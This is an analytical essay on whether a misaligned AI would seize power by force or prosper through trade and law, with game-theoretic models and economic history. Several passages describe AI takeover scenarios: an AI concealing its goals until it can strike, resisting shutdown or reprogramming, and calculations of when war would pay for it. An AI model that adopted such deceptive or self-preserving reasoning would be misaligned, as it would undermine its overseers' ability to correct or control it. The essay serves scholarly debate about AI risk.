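# Is the World a Zero-Sum Game? Long-Run Growth, Falling Violence and the Argument Against Violent AI Takeover

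## The argument from a richer and less violent world

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a powerful system would try to seize the world by force. One argument from economics is that it probably would not, because fighting is a poor way to get rich. Its proponents point out that over the past few centuries the human population multiplied, incomes rose, and starvation and murder grew rarer. They credit most of the improvement to people making and trading things, and they expect a capable AI to draw the same lesson. They summarize this by saying that the world is not a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses.

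Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was making a version of this argument by 1994. About thirty years later, Matthew Barnett developed it into an explicit comparison between trade and takeover. Barnett is now a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models. The best-known proponents of the view they oppose are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

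### The terms, and the fear

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's charter, which is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The paper adds that an AGI can pursue a high-level goal through a long and complicated plan at least as well as a person can. It need not be conscious. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task.

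A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and other humans do not want. Misalignment does not imply malice, and it can be partial. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent. The owner would much prefer a replacement with an 80 percent overlap, and so has a strong reason to switch the first AI off or reprogram it. The AI has a reason to resist, because either step would stop it from achieving its goals.

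Almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources. An AI that wants to make paperclips, the standard example, needs metal, energy, factories and computers. An AI that wants to prove theorems needs energy and computers too, and neither can finish its work if somebody turns it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals require the same means. It seems likely to lead to conflict, since humans own the resources and can turn the AI off. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* claims that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so an AI with such goals will try to do it.

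Barnett distinguishes violent takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world by force against human resistance, from peaceful takeover, in which humans willingly hand over power through law and commerce. His argument is only about the violent kind, and he thinks the peaceful kind would probably be good or at least neutral. The argument is therefore consistent with a future in which AIs lawfully own nearly everything.

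Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who set out to raise an owl as a helper before any of them has worked out how to tame one. He leaves the ending open but, as *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* observes, implies that it goes badly for the sparrows. Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which attacks their thesis, summarizes it as the claim that present training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike human ones, and that once those AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why an AI that was merely indifferent to humanity would still destroy it.

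Yudkowsky also expects a misaligned AI to hide its aims until it is nearly certain that its first open strike will succeed. An economist who answered his premises one by one at Econlib (2016) agreed with that, but sided with Hanson in rejecting the idea that an AI's abilities would race ahead of everyone else's. Speed matters because, as *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out, the classic case for alarm relies heavily on AIs that could take over very easily and by many different routes. For an AI with a smaller advantage, the choice of whether to attempt a takeover is much more complicated.

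### Five statements

The optimistic argument comes in several versions, and few of its advocates set out every step. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The total of wealth is not fixed.
2. Agents have done better by cooperation than by conflict, as the long-run record shows: larger populations, higher incomes, less starvation and fewer murders.
3. A capable AI will want resources, and will weigh costs against benefits in deciding how to get them.
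4. It will therefore expect more from trade and law than from war.
5. So a violent takeover is unlikely.

Statements 1 and 2 are factual, and historians and economists can check them without knowing anything about AI. But Statement 2 includes both a set of trends and the explanation that cooperation produced them. Someone could accept every number and still dispute that explanation.

Statement 3 is theoretical and applies the economist's standard model of a rational agent to a machine. Optimists and pessimists both accept it, because both of their arguments require an AI that wants resources and plans sensibly. They first disagree at statement 4, which combines a general theory about when fighting is worthwhile with a guess about the circumstances of a future AI. Statement 5 is a forecast about AI.

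A little algebra shows what statement 4 requires. Let *T* be what an AI expects to get by staying within the law. Let *W* be what it would have after winning a war and *L* what it would have after losing one, let *p* be its chance of winning, and let *C* be the cost of the fighting. For an AI that simply maximises its expected gains, war is the better choice only if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > *T*.

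Statements 1 and 2 are meant to show that *T* is large, and the waste and risk of war suggest that the left-hand side is small. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts with a starker test of when a creature would take one person's belongings. At first glance, a creature able to take them would do so whenever they were worth more to it, after subtracting what it would lose by stealing them, than anything their owner might produce with them.

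### Who has argued it, and in what form

People also make statements 1 and 2 outside the AI debate. In *Zero-sum thinking is just another way that war is waged*, the columnist Noah Smith (2018) complained that zero-sum thinking was replacing the "win-win" thinking of much of the twentieth century. He wrote that war was a more or less constant feature of human life for most of the past 3,000 years. Relying on the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he claimed that violence has since become a shocking rarity, though he allowed that a giant nuclear war could wipe everybody out tomorrow. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* extends this picture to machines, saying that voluntary cooperation got civilisation to where it is and that AIs are now joining the game.

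Hanson bases his version of the argument on the reasons the strong rarely gang up on the weak. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* he quotes his own 1994 essay on "uploads", human minds copied into computers, which points out that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group, such as blonds, might be next. Most societies could likewise kill their retirees and keep the money. But this would be hard to organise, and once people had done it to one group, everyone else would have cause to worry. A group with ties throughout society would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest another victim. Hanson concludes that robots would have no more reason to exterminate humans than humans now have to exterminate the retired, provided that the robots live among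 people and gain power gradually, under the same law that people use among themselves.

Hanson connects this to the historical record in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that was neutral about their existence. Hanson answers that people have greatly reduced war and theft over the last few centuries, mainly by getting better at making commitments and monitoring the acts that matter, and that empathy with distant strangers contributed little. He sees no special reason why peace with robots should depend on shared values if peace among humans does not. He admits that nobody can guarantee the trend will continue. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible person would ask whether the locals respect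 property and pay little attention to their answers to surveys about values.

Garett Jones, another George Mason economist, argued on Twitter that enormous differences of power already exist, and that the powerful mostly trade with the weak even though they could destroy them and take what they have. He asked why this should change for something even more powerful, if trade is so profitable and war so costly.

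A common objection is that people do not trade with ants. Barnett responds that if humans could offer mosquitoes a steady supply of stored blood in return for never biting anyone, both species would gain, and he thinks the blood would cost less than eradication. No such bargain exists because mosquitoes cannot understand an offer or keep a promise. He argues that the usual obstacle to trade is a failure to coordinate, and that a gap in power does not prevent trade by itself.

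Barnett's fullest statement is an outline for an essay, which he posted online for comment in 2023 or early 2024, when GPT-4 was the newest large model. It begins with the story he wants to reject. In that story, someone builds an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, whose ideal world would be very bad by human standards. While it is weak, it lies about its values to avoid being shut down. When it is strong enough, it strikes and takes over the world. Then it remakes the universe to suit itself, with nothing to restrain it.

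Barnett accepts that AIs may have bad values and lie, but he rejects the prediction that they will attack humans, along with the outcomes that are supposed to follow. In his alternative scenario, AIs keep compromising, trading and obeying laws indefinitely, for the same reasons humans do. Since those laws would develop from today's, humans would probably keep their legal rights and much of the wealth from their investments, even after becoming relatively powerless.

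He has two objections to the takeover story. One is that no single agent is likely to be able to take over, because it would face rival AIs of comparable power, much as no person, firm or country today holds most of the world's wealth or strength. Barnett and colleagues later gave Microsoft as an example of an agent with intermediate power, which nobody could easily switch off like a tool but which could not easily conquer the world.

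His other objection applies even to an AI that could win. Such an AI has a choice. It can try to take over the world and steal everyone's possessions, or it can work within a system of compromise, trade and law, get very rich, and buy all the paperclips it wants. How easy the takeover would be does not settle the matter, Barnett argues, because a rational agent compares the net gain from conquest with the net gain from the lawful route. He gives three reasons for thinking that the lawful route usually wins:

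- War is wasteful. Whatever an AI spends on fighting it could have spent on producing something.
- War is risky. Unless victory is certain, the AI might lose everything, which matters a great deal to an agent with any aversion to risk.
- Human weakness cuts both ways. An AI that could defeat all of humanity together would gain little by doing so, because humans would pose no real threat to its power. Elsewhere he compares this to Jeff Bezos robbing a worker on the minimum wage.

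In other exchanges he adds that AIs would want secure property for their own sake. Each AI would have other AIs to fear, and newer models would eventually make it obsolete, so setting a precedent for robbing the outdated would be dangerous. A plot could also leak, and would be more likely to leak if it needed more allies.

Barnett accepts that wars break out when someone is irrational, refuses to compromise or misjudges the odds. In April 2024, replying to *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he based statement 4 on a view he attributed to a large share of social scientists, perhaps most, that war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade between rational parties who are well enough informed and able to negotiate.

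He has put numbers on his conclusion at least three times, and they measure different things. In the outline he gave a catastrophic AI takeover within about fifty years a chance of maybe 10 percent, and thought it perhaps significantly more likely in the very long run. When asked, he leaned towards counting in calendar years rather than years as fast-thinking machines would experience them. In 2024 he put human extinction from AI this century at under 20 percent, in response to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, where by his account several people put it above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development. Later, at Mechanize, he told a critic that misaligned AI had around a 5 percent chance of directly causing human extinction if transformative AI (roughly, AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) arrives this century.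 Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, so the drop from 10 to 5 does not by itself mean that he had grown more confident.

Barnett relies on these numbers in his policy views. He calls violent disempowerment unlikely but possible, and thinks the risk is low enough to accept because faster medical progress could save billions of lives.

Salib and Goldstein accept much of the same economics but make a different forecast. Under present law, an AI is its maker's property and can make no enforceable bargain. In their model, each side's best move is therefore to disable or destroy the other, even though both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could make many small exchanges, whose expected gains would together outweigh anything either could win by attacking. So in their view, statement 4 becomes true only after the law changes.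 Barnett has moved some way towards the same condition. When a reader asked whether he was predicting that humans would remove AIs' motives to revolt, perhaps by granting them legal rights, or recommending that they do so, he replied that he meant both.

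## What makes an interaction zero-sum

The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The field dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. "Zero-sum" has a narrower meaning in game theory than in conversation.

### Players, options and payoffs

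A game in this sense consists of a list of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number showing how much a player values the whole outcome, so it already includes any kindness or spite the player feels towards the others. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do. If they always add up to some other number, the game is constant-sum. MathWorld's *Zero-Sum Game* explains that subtracting that number from one player's payoffs gives a zero-sum game with the same incentives.

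Adding up payoffs requires a common unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got one by assuming that everybody wants money, that people can divide and transfer it freely, and that an amount of money is the same thing as the satisfaction it brings. Without these assumptions the sum means very little, as the LessWrong post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* shows with a children's game. Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails". Alice wins if they match and Bob wins if they don't. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the total is always 1. If Alice's wins score 100 instead, her preferences are the same and she has no reason to play differently, but the total is now 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob does.

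The post proposes a test for zero-sum games that doesn't require adding up the players' payoffs. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If no possible outcome of a game is a Pareto improvement on any other, the players are complete adversaries, which is what "zero-sum" is meant to convey.

Complete adversaries have nothing to negotiate, and anything that hurts one helps the other. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that such cases were rare. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that pure conflict would arise in a war of complete extermination, "otherwise not even in war", because enemies usually share an interest in limiting the damage. He called games that combine conflict with mutual dependence "mixed-motive". In a later preface, he recalled that John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become Britain's defence minister,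 had always known that enemies could have common interests but had assumed that these were separate from the conflict. He learned from the book that a conflict could itself be non-zero-sum.

Schelling used Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty to show that the same situation can be zero-sum or not, depending on the payoffs. The two men are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they choose different stations and Moriarty wins it when they choose the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both win a prize for choosing the same station, they have no conflict. If both win only by choosing the same station, but Holmes's prize is larger at one station and Moriarty's is larger at another, they have a mixed-motive game.

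Whether an interaction is zero-sum depends just as much on which players are counted. Suppose two people take 30 coins from a third and split them evenly. The interaction is positive-sum if we count only the robbers, who gain 15 coins each, but all three people together have as many coins as before. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* mentions the general result that adding one more player can turn any game into part of a zero-sum game. This matters for the argument about AI because several AIs that divided up human property among themselves would also get richer by cooperating.

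An interaction is positive-sum if at least one of its possible outcomes leaves every party better off than they would otherwise be. The label therefore depends on what would otherwise have happened. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined two people arm-wrestling for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum compared with splitting the bar, positive-sum compared with neither person getting a bar, and negative-sum compared with each getting one.

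We can call "the world" zero-sum or positive-sum only after specifying who is playing, what they can do, what they want and what would happen if they didn't play. An AI might sell software to a customer while arguing with its owner about being switched off, and those are two different games.

### Four claims about a growing world

In everyday use, "the world isn't zero-sum" covers at least four claims:

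- Total wealth grows.
- A given exchange benefits both sides.
- Everyone ends up better off.
- Nobody gains by attacking.

Writers often conflate growth in total wealth with interactions that benefit everyone involved. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to create a world full of winners* offers the growth of world output, from under $1 trillion before about 1800 to more than $110 trillion, as the most obvious example of collaboration creating "positive-sum" systems. *Fight Zero-Sum Bias* finds abundant evidence that the pie can grow and that win-win opportunities abound. Both claims may well be right, but the first doesn't establish the second. Total wealth can grow even in a country full of burglars, as long as people produce more than the burglars destroy.

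A single exchange is easier to judge. One answer in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) gives the example of herders who trade wool and milk for farmers' grain and fruit. Both groups gain because each gives up its surplus. People outside the exchange may still lose. A new machine, for example, may benefit its maker and buyers but put the makers of the old one out of work.

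Some people would still call the new machine positive-sum, because they use the term for any change that increases total resources. *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* (2026) objects that if A gains $5 and B loses $2, the total rises by $3 but B is still poorer. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It becomes a Pareto improvement only if they actually pay. According to the post, this requires that the winnings be transferable and divisible, that everyone know who gained and lost how much, and that the winners be able to commit in advance to paying. A government that seizes land for a railway usually pays the market price, but the owner often still feels cheated, because someone who hasn't already sold at that price probably values the land more.

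The forecast about AI depends most on the claim that nobody gains by attacking, but that claim doesn't follow from the other three. The prisoner's dilemma from game theory shows why. In a version with two neighbouring powers instead of two suspects, each has 5 if they never meet and 8 if they live in peace and trade. If one attacks while the other is unprepared, the attacker gets 10 and the neighbour is left with 1. If both attack, each has 3.

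| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | A 8, B 8 | A 1, B 10 |
| **A attacks** | A 10, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

The interaction is positive-sum, since peace gives both sides more than they would have had alone. If B keeps the peace, A gets 10 by attacking and 8 by not attacking. If B attacks, A gets 3 by attacking and 1 by not attacking. Attacking is better for A either way, and B can reason the same way. So both attack and get 3 each, which is less than they would have had alone.

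The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs temptation (here 10), reward (8), punishment (3) and sucker (1). Only their order matters, so making the reward for peace ten times larger would change nothing if the temptation were still larger. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma under present law.

Repetition can make peace the better choice. Suppose that each side responds to an attack by attacking in every later round. An attacker then gains an extra 2 once but loses 5 in each later round, so peace is better whenever the chance of another round is above two in seven. This fails if both sides know which round is the last. They will attack in that round, so they have no reason to keep the peace in the round before, and so on back to the start. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician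 Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither tutored nor untutored subjects followed that reasoning. Repetition also helps only if the victim can still retaliate, and after a successful takeover there would be no victim left to do so.

### Rank, land and matter

Growth seems least relevant when people want something whose supply is fixed. Rank is the purest example, since only one person can be the richest. Suppose the two neighbours above care only about how far ahead they are. Peace is then worth 0 to each (8 minus 8), and so is mutual attack. A one-sided attack is worth 9 to the attacker and −9 to the victim. The same acts, with the same material results, are now a zero-sum game, and making both neighbours richer would not change that.

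Most people want other things besides rank. The engineer Eric Drexler has suggested that great abundance could end poverty without changing the order of wealth. In his 2018 London talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagined billionaires at the top building starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but it offers much less to those who want to overtake someone. Drexler acknowledges in his 2024 essay of the same name that the desire for power over others remains a problem. If an AI wanted control for its own sake, and humans wanted to keep control, making both richer would not settle the dispute.

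The number of acres may be fixed this year, so a contest over land is zero-sum in acres, but people rarely value every acre alike. Suppose two farmers claim the same two fields. The river field is worth 10 to the first farmer and 2 to the second, while the hill field is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second. In a contest over either field alone, one farmer's gain is the other's loss. If they tossed a coin for each field, each farmer could expect 6, but if each takes the field he values more, both get 10. Schelling noted that two games of pure conflict, played together, leave room for a bargain unless both sides value the two stakes in the same proportion. War also adds outcomes in which the crops burn and neither farmer gets them, and economists who explain war as failed bargaining start with this waste.

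The supply of matter and energy is also finite, though the limit is distant. Drexler puts the power available in the solar system at about 10²⁶ watts, trillions of times what humanity uses now. That limit hardly matters to people planning for the next century, but it matters a great deal to a patient agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Such an agent cares about how the stock is finally divided, and economic growth only puts that stock to use. The agent can't make paperclips from any matter that humans keep. Even so, the agent and humans are not complete adversaries if fighting would waste some of the stock, or if humans would be content with a small part of it.

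### Does a larger total make shares less worth fighting over?

Drexler argues that growth can give parties a reason for peace even while they dispute their shares. He accepts that dividing a given total is zero-sum in resources. But if the total is about to grow enormously, he argues, each party should care much more about getting a decent share than about getting the biggest one.

Suppose two parties hold 50 units each, and the total rises by half, to 150. If one takes 90 percent, the other is left with 15, much less than it had before. If the total instead rises a thousandfold, to 100,000, a 10 percent share is 10,000 units, 200 times what each party started with. Both could then be very happy with a wide range of divisions.

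The argument depends on an assumption about utility, a measure of how much an agent values what it has. Drexler uses the logarithm of resources, a standard choice under which each extra unit matters less than the one before. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

With logarithmic utility, having 90 percent of the total instead of 50 percent adds about 0.59 in utility whatever the total's size, but a greedy party puts more at risk as the total grows. If the total grows by 50 percent, half of it is worth only 0.41 more than the 50 units the party started with, so the extra gain from taking 90 percent is larger than the whole gain from a fair division. If the total grows a thousandfold, half of it is worth 6.9 more than those 50 units. The extra gain from taking 90 percent is then less than a tenth of the gain from a fair division,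 and trying to grab it could provoke a conflict that destroys everything. Drexler thinks the logarithm understates his case, since most people would be far keener to double an ordinary income than to double a fortune they had just been promised.

Drexler says that the parties must face the whole expansion as a single decision. At 3.5 percent a year, which he gives as typical world growth, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, so people who decide one year at a time only ever face the small case. He also sets aside most of the problem of fear. A richer neighbour can buy more weapons, so a state may attack it even without wanting its wealth. Drexler believes that good enough defences could make one side's wealth harmless to the other, but says that this needs more investigation.

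Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of taking everything by force and a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Fighting has no other downside, and the alternative is an equal split. The AI's utility from *x* units is ln(1 + *x*), where the 1 makes the utility of having nothing zero instead of minus infinity. If there are 100 units in total, fighting has an expected utility of 0.9 × ln(101), or 4.15, and the split has a utility of ln(51), or 3.93, so the AI fights. The last two columns of the table show the smallest share that would persuade an agent not to fight, first for this AI and then for one with linear utility, which values every unit equally.

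| Total | Value of fighting | Value of an equal split | Smallest acceptable share, ln(1 + *x*) | Smallest acceptable share, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.15 | 3.93 | 63% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6.218 | 6.217 | 50% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 8.29 | 8.52 | 40% | 90% |

At 1,000 the first AI is almost indifferent, and at 10,000 it prefers the split. Drexler's argument works for this AI, but the result depends heavily on its chance of winning, *p*. An equal split becomes the better choice once the total exceeds roughly 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − *p*), which is about 1,000 when *p* is 90 percent, about a million at 95 percent and about 10³⁰ at 99 percent. An AI certain of victory would fight whatever the total. Growth on any ordinary scale would therefore do little to restrain the AI that Yudkowsky fears, which strikes only when it is nearly certain to win.

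Logarithmic utility keeps rising without limit, though more and more slowly. An agent whose utility has an upper limit would switch to preferring an equal split at a much smaller total. If its utility were *x*/(1 + *x*), which never reaches 1, it would prefer an equal split to a 99 percent chance of everything once the total passed 98.

The linear agent demands 90 percent of 10,000 just as it demanded 90 percent of 100. It may not have to fight, because an opponent whose wants level off might gladly accept a tenth of a vast total. But if fighting has a fixed cost, growth makes the linear agent demand a larger share. Suppose war costs 20 units. When the total is 100, war would use up a fifth of it, so the agent will settle for 70 percent. When the total is 10,000, the same war would use up only 0.2 percent, and the agent holds out for 89.8 percent. Growth therefore favours peace only among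 agents whose wants level off.

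## Growth in population and income, and the decline of starvation

The world's total wealth is not fixed. World income per person rose by 1,271 percent, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). The population also grew more than sevenfold, so the world produced roughly a hundred times as much in 2020 as in 1820. That growth is too large to be the result of any plausible error in the data.

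In the ten thousand years or so before 1820, the world's population grew at least a hundredfold, but income per person seems to have barely changed. The usual explanation is that land was scarce, so each additional family left its neighbours with a little less. If that is right, most of the long-run record of people getting richer together comes from the last two hundred years.

### Counting people

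The U.S. Census Bureau publishes a table of scholars' estimates of world population going back to 10,000 BC. The figures below are the lowest and highest estimates for each date, followed by the United Nations figure for 2024 from Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). The last column gives the slowest and fastest growth consistent with these figures.

| Year | World population | Yearly growth until the next date |
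|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1–10 million | 0.03–0.06% |
| AD 1 | 170–400 million | 0.004–0.08% |
| 1500 | 425–540 million | 0.26–0.36% |
| 1900 | 1.55–1.76 billion | 0.6–1.0% |
| 1950 | 2.40–2.56 billion | 1.6–1.7% |
| 2024 | nearly 8.2 billion | |

Population grew much faster after 1500 than before, under any of the estimates. How fast it grew before then depends on how many people were alive in AD 1. A figure of 400 million implies almost no growth over the next fifteen centuries, while 170 million implies faster growth in those centuries than while farming was spreading.

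Even these ranges may be too narrow. Most economists who need ancient population figures use the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls most of the atlas's figures before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted to having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave totals for both. Their series for Burma starts in 400 BC, although their earliest evidence was a count of houses in 1783. For 35 percent of countries, they assumed the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. Their world totals are close to those of earlier scholars, but Guinnane points out that this agreement is largely a result of how they constructed the totals.

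Modern population figures are much more accurate, though still not exact. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected 8.2 billion people for July 2026, but the UN estimated that the world had nearly reached that total two years earlier. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while the Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

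### The Malthusian trap

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until it presses against the food supply. Economists now call an economy Malthusian if extra people absorb any extra output, so that income per person stays near subsistence. It works like this:

1. Somebody finds a better way to farm, and output per person rises.
2. Better-fed people have more children who survive, so the population grows.
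3. The land does not grow. Each additional worker on it adds less than the one before.
4. Income per person falls until births only just replace deaths, and the population stops growing.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts this into a formula. Let *A* be the level of technology, *p* the number of people and *α* a number between 0 and 1. If the amount of land is fixed and we count it as 1, total output is *Ap^α*, and income per person is

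*y* = *A* / *p*^(1 − *α*).

The exponent 1 − *α* is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at about a third on a generous estimate. Income per person is then *A* divided by the cube root of the population. If inventors double *A*, income per person doubles at first. The population then grows until its cube root has also doubled, which takes eight times as many people. Total output is also eight times larger, so income per person is back at its original level.

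This is why population could grow for millennia while income hardly did. The process holds people at whatever income makes births equal deaths, which need not be the edge of starvation. Kremer notes that this income can differ between countries. Where people marry late and have fewer children, for example, they can stay somewhat better off.

Even a Malthusian economy isn't strictly zero-sum, since extra workers increase total output. But each adds less than the average worker produces, which leaves less for everyone else. A family that drove its neighbours off their fields would have gained, at least until it had enough descendants to fill the extra land.

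### People as a source of ideas

Kremer wanted to explain where improvements in technology came from. He started from the fact that ideas are "nonrival", so one farmer can use a new design of plough without leaving any less of it for the next. Inventing the plough also costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will come up with twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

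In the simplest version of the model, technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* measures how inventive each person is. Since population follows technology, it grows at the rate

*gp* / (1 − *α*).

So a population twice as large should grow twice as fast in percentage terms. That is much more explosive than exponential growth, in which the percentage stays the same.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people, and the line relating the two passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results.

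Growth like this cannot continue, because the formula gives an infinite population at a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve in 1960 and predicted, presumably in jest, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer's coefficient, applied to the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990, gives nearly the same date. The actual population on von Foerster's date was a little over eight billion. Growth had already fallen below Kremer's line by the 1970s, because people were having fewer children as they got richer.

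The early part of the test is weaker than it looks. Kremer took his figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones, including 170 million for AD 1, the lowest estimate in the Census Bureau's table. He reports growth of 0.037 percent a year before that date and 0.073 percent between then and 1600, and takes this as evidence that growth was accelerating long before the Industrial Revolution. But if the population in AD 1 was 300 million, as the UN estimated in 1999, and his other figures are right, growth was 0.043 percent before and 0.037 percent after. McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure partly on the grounds that it better fitted the rising curve they thought everybody accepted. Kremer considered whether their assumptions might have biased the result, and argued that any smooth exponential growth they had built in would count against his hypothesis. That answers part of the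 worry, but does little to justify a figure chosen partly to make the curve bend upwards.

His other test needs less precise data. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several groups of people off from one another. All had started with similar technology, so the largest regions, which had the most people, should have advanced the fastest.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
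|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers who had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither of these weapons and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the chance of all five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

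However, five cases are very few, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the number in his table. He had also used a low estimate for the Americas, so the true gap may be wider.

The nonrivalry of ideas gives the optimists a better argument than growth alone does. People can learn of an invention without taking anything from its inventor, while seizing a field gains them only that field. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich mainly because it can use technology invented elsewhere. But conquerors can spread ideas just as merchants can, and Kremer's model includes neither trade nor law. It explains why a larger connected population is more inventive, but it does not assume that the population is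 at peace.

### When deaths made survivors richer

According to Kremer, the Black Death reduced Europe's population by a third. If land's share of output is a third, the same formula implies that losing that many people lowers total output by about 24 percent but raises income per survivor by about 14 percent. In a competitive market, wages would rise by the same 14 percent because workers would be scarcer, and total rent to landowners would fall by 24 percent.

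Normally the gain would not last, because better-paid workers would have more children and fill the land again. In *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, Voigtländer and Voth (2013) try to explain why European incomes nevertheless rose and stayed higher between 1350 and 1700. They find that better technology accounts for only a small part of the rise, and that changes in births and deaths mattered far more.

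*The Three Horsemen of Growth*, an earlier version of a paper by Voth and Voigtländer, is about plague, war and cities. It begins with the large rise in wages after the Black Death. People with money to spare bought more goods made in towns, so more people moved to towns to make them. Early modern towns were filthy, and their inhabitants died younger than country people. Higher incomes also gave rulers more tax revenue, which they spent on wars, and armies spread disease well beyond the battlefield. Growing trade also spread disease. More deaths kept the population down and wages up, which led to more towns, trade and war.

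In the model, Europe had more than one steady state, and the plague was a large enough shock to move it from a poor, crowded one to a richer one with higher mortality. *The Three Horsemen of Riches* reports that this process can explain Europe's urbanisation and its higher incomes in 1700 without any technological change. It concludes that wars contributed substantially to Europe's rise, even though they did harm in the short run.

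Because this model is calibrated, it shows only that the mechanism was large enough to produce the rise. Better farming or later marriage may also have contributed. The result is still a serious problem for treating rising income per person as evidence of cooperation, since people here got richer because others died, and trade helped raise incomes partly by spreading germs.

The wage gain gives a would-be conqueror less encouragement, because it went to survivors in general, including those on the losing side, while total output shrank. A king who wanted more revenue would have been better off if the peasants had lived. The size of the gain also depends on how much of production comes from land and other assets that remain after people die. If land's share were a tenth, losing a third of the population would raise income per survivor by only about 4 percent, not counting the benefit of any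 buildings and machines they inherited.

### How the world got out

Plague and war cannot explain the fourteenfold rise in income since 1820, which took place while the population was growing faster than ever before. Kremer's model offers one explanation. With land's share at a third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income constant. When technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population growth of 0.3 percent is enough. When it improves by 1 percent a year, the population would have to grow by 3 percent, and world population growth has never been much above 2 percent. As the number of inventors rose, technology improved too fast for population growth to keep income from rising.

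Birth rates then fell, and Kremer lists several reasons why richer people might have fewer children. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time raising a child, particularly as women's pay rises relative to men's. Education also changes what parents want for their children, and the flow of money between generations shifts. Once income passes a certain level, further income growth therefore slows population growth, and most of the extra output goes to people already alive.

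Neither step explains why industrialisation began in Britain. Robert Allen, an economic historian, emphasises that British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to build machines that burned coal to save labour. Joel Mokyr gives more credit to a culture in which scholars and craftsmen across Europe shared what they learned. Douglass North and Barry Weingast point to the limits that Parliament placed on the crown after 1688, which made it harder for the king to default on debts or seize property. Kenneth Pomeranz asks why the richest part of China did not industrialise first, and attributes much of the difference to the location of coal and to the American land that Europeans had taken.

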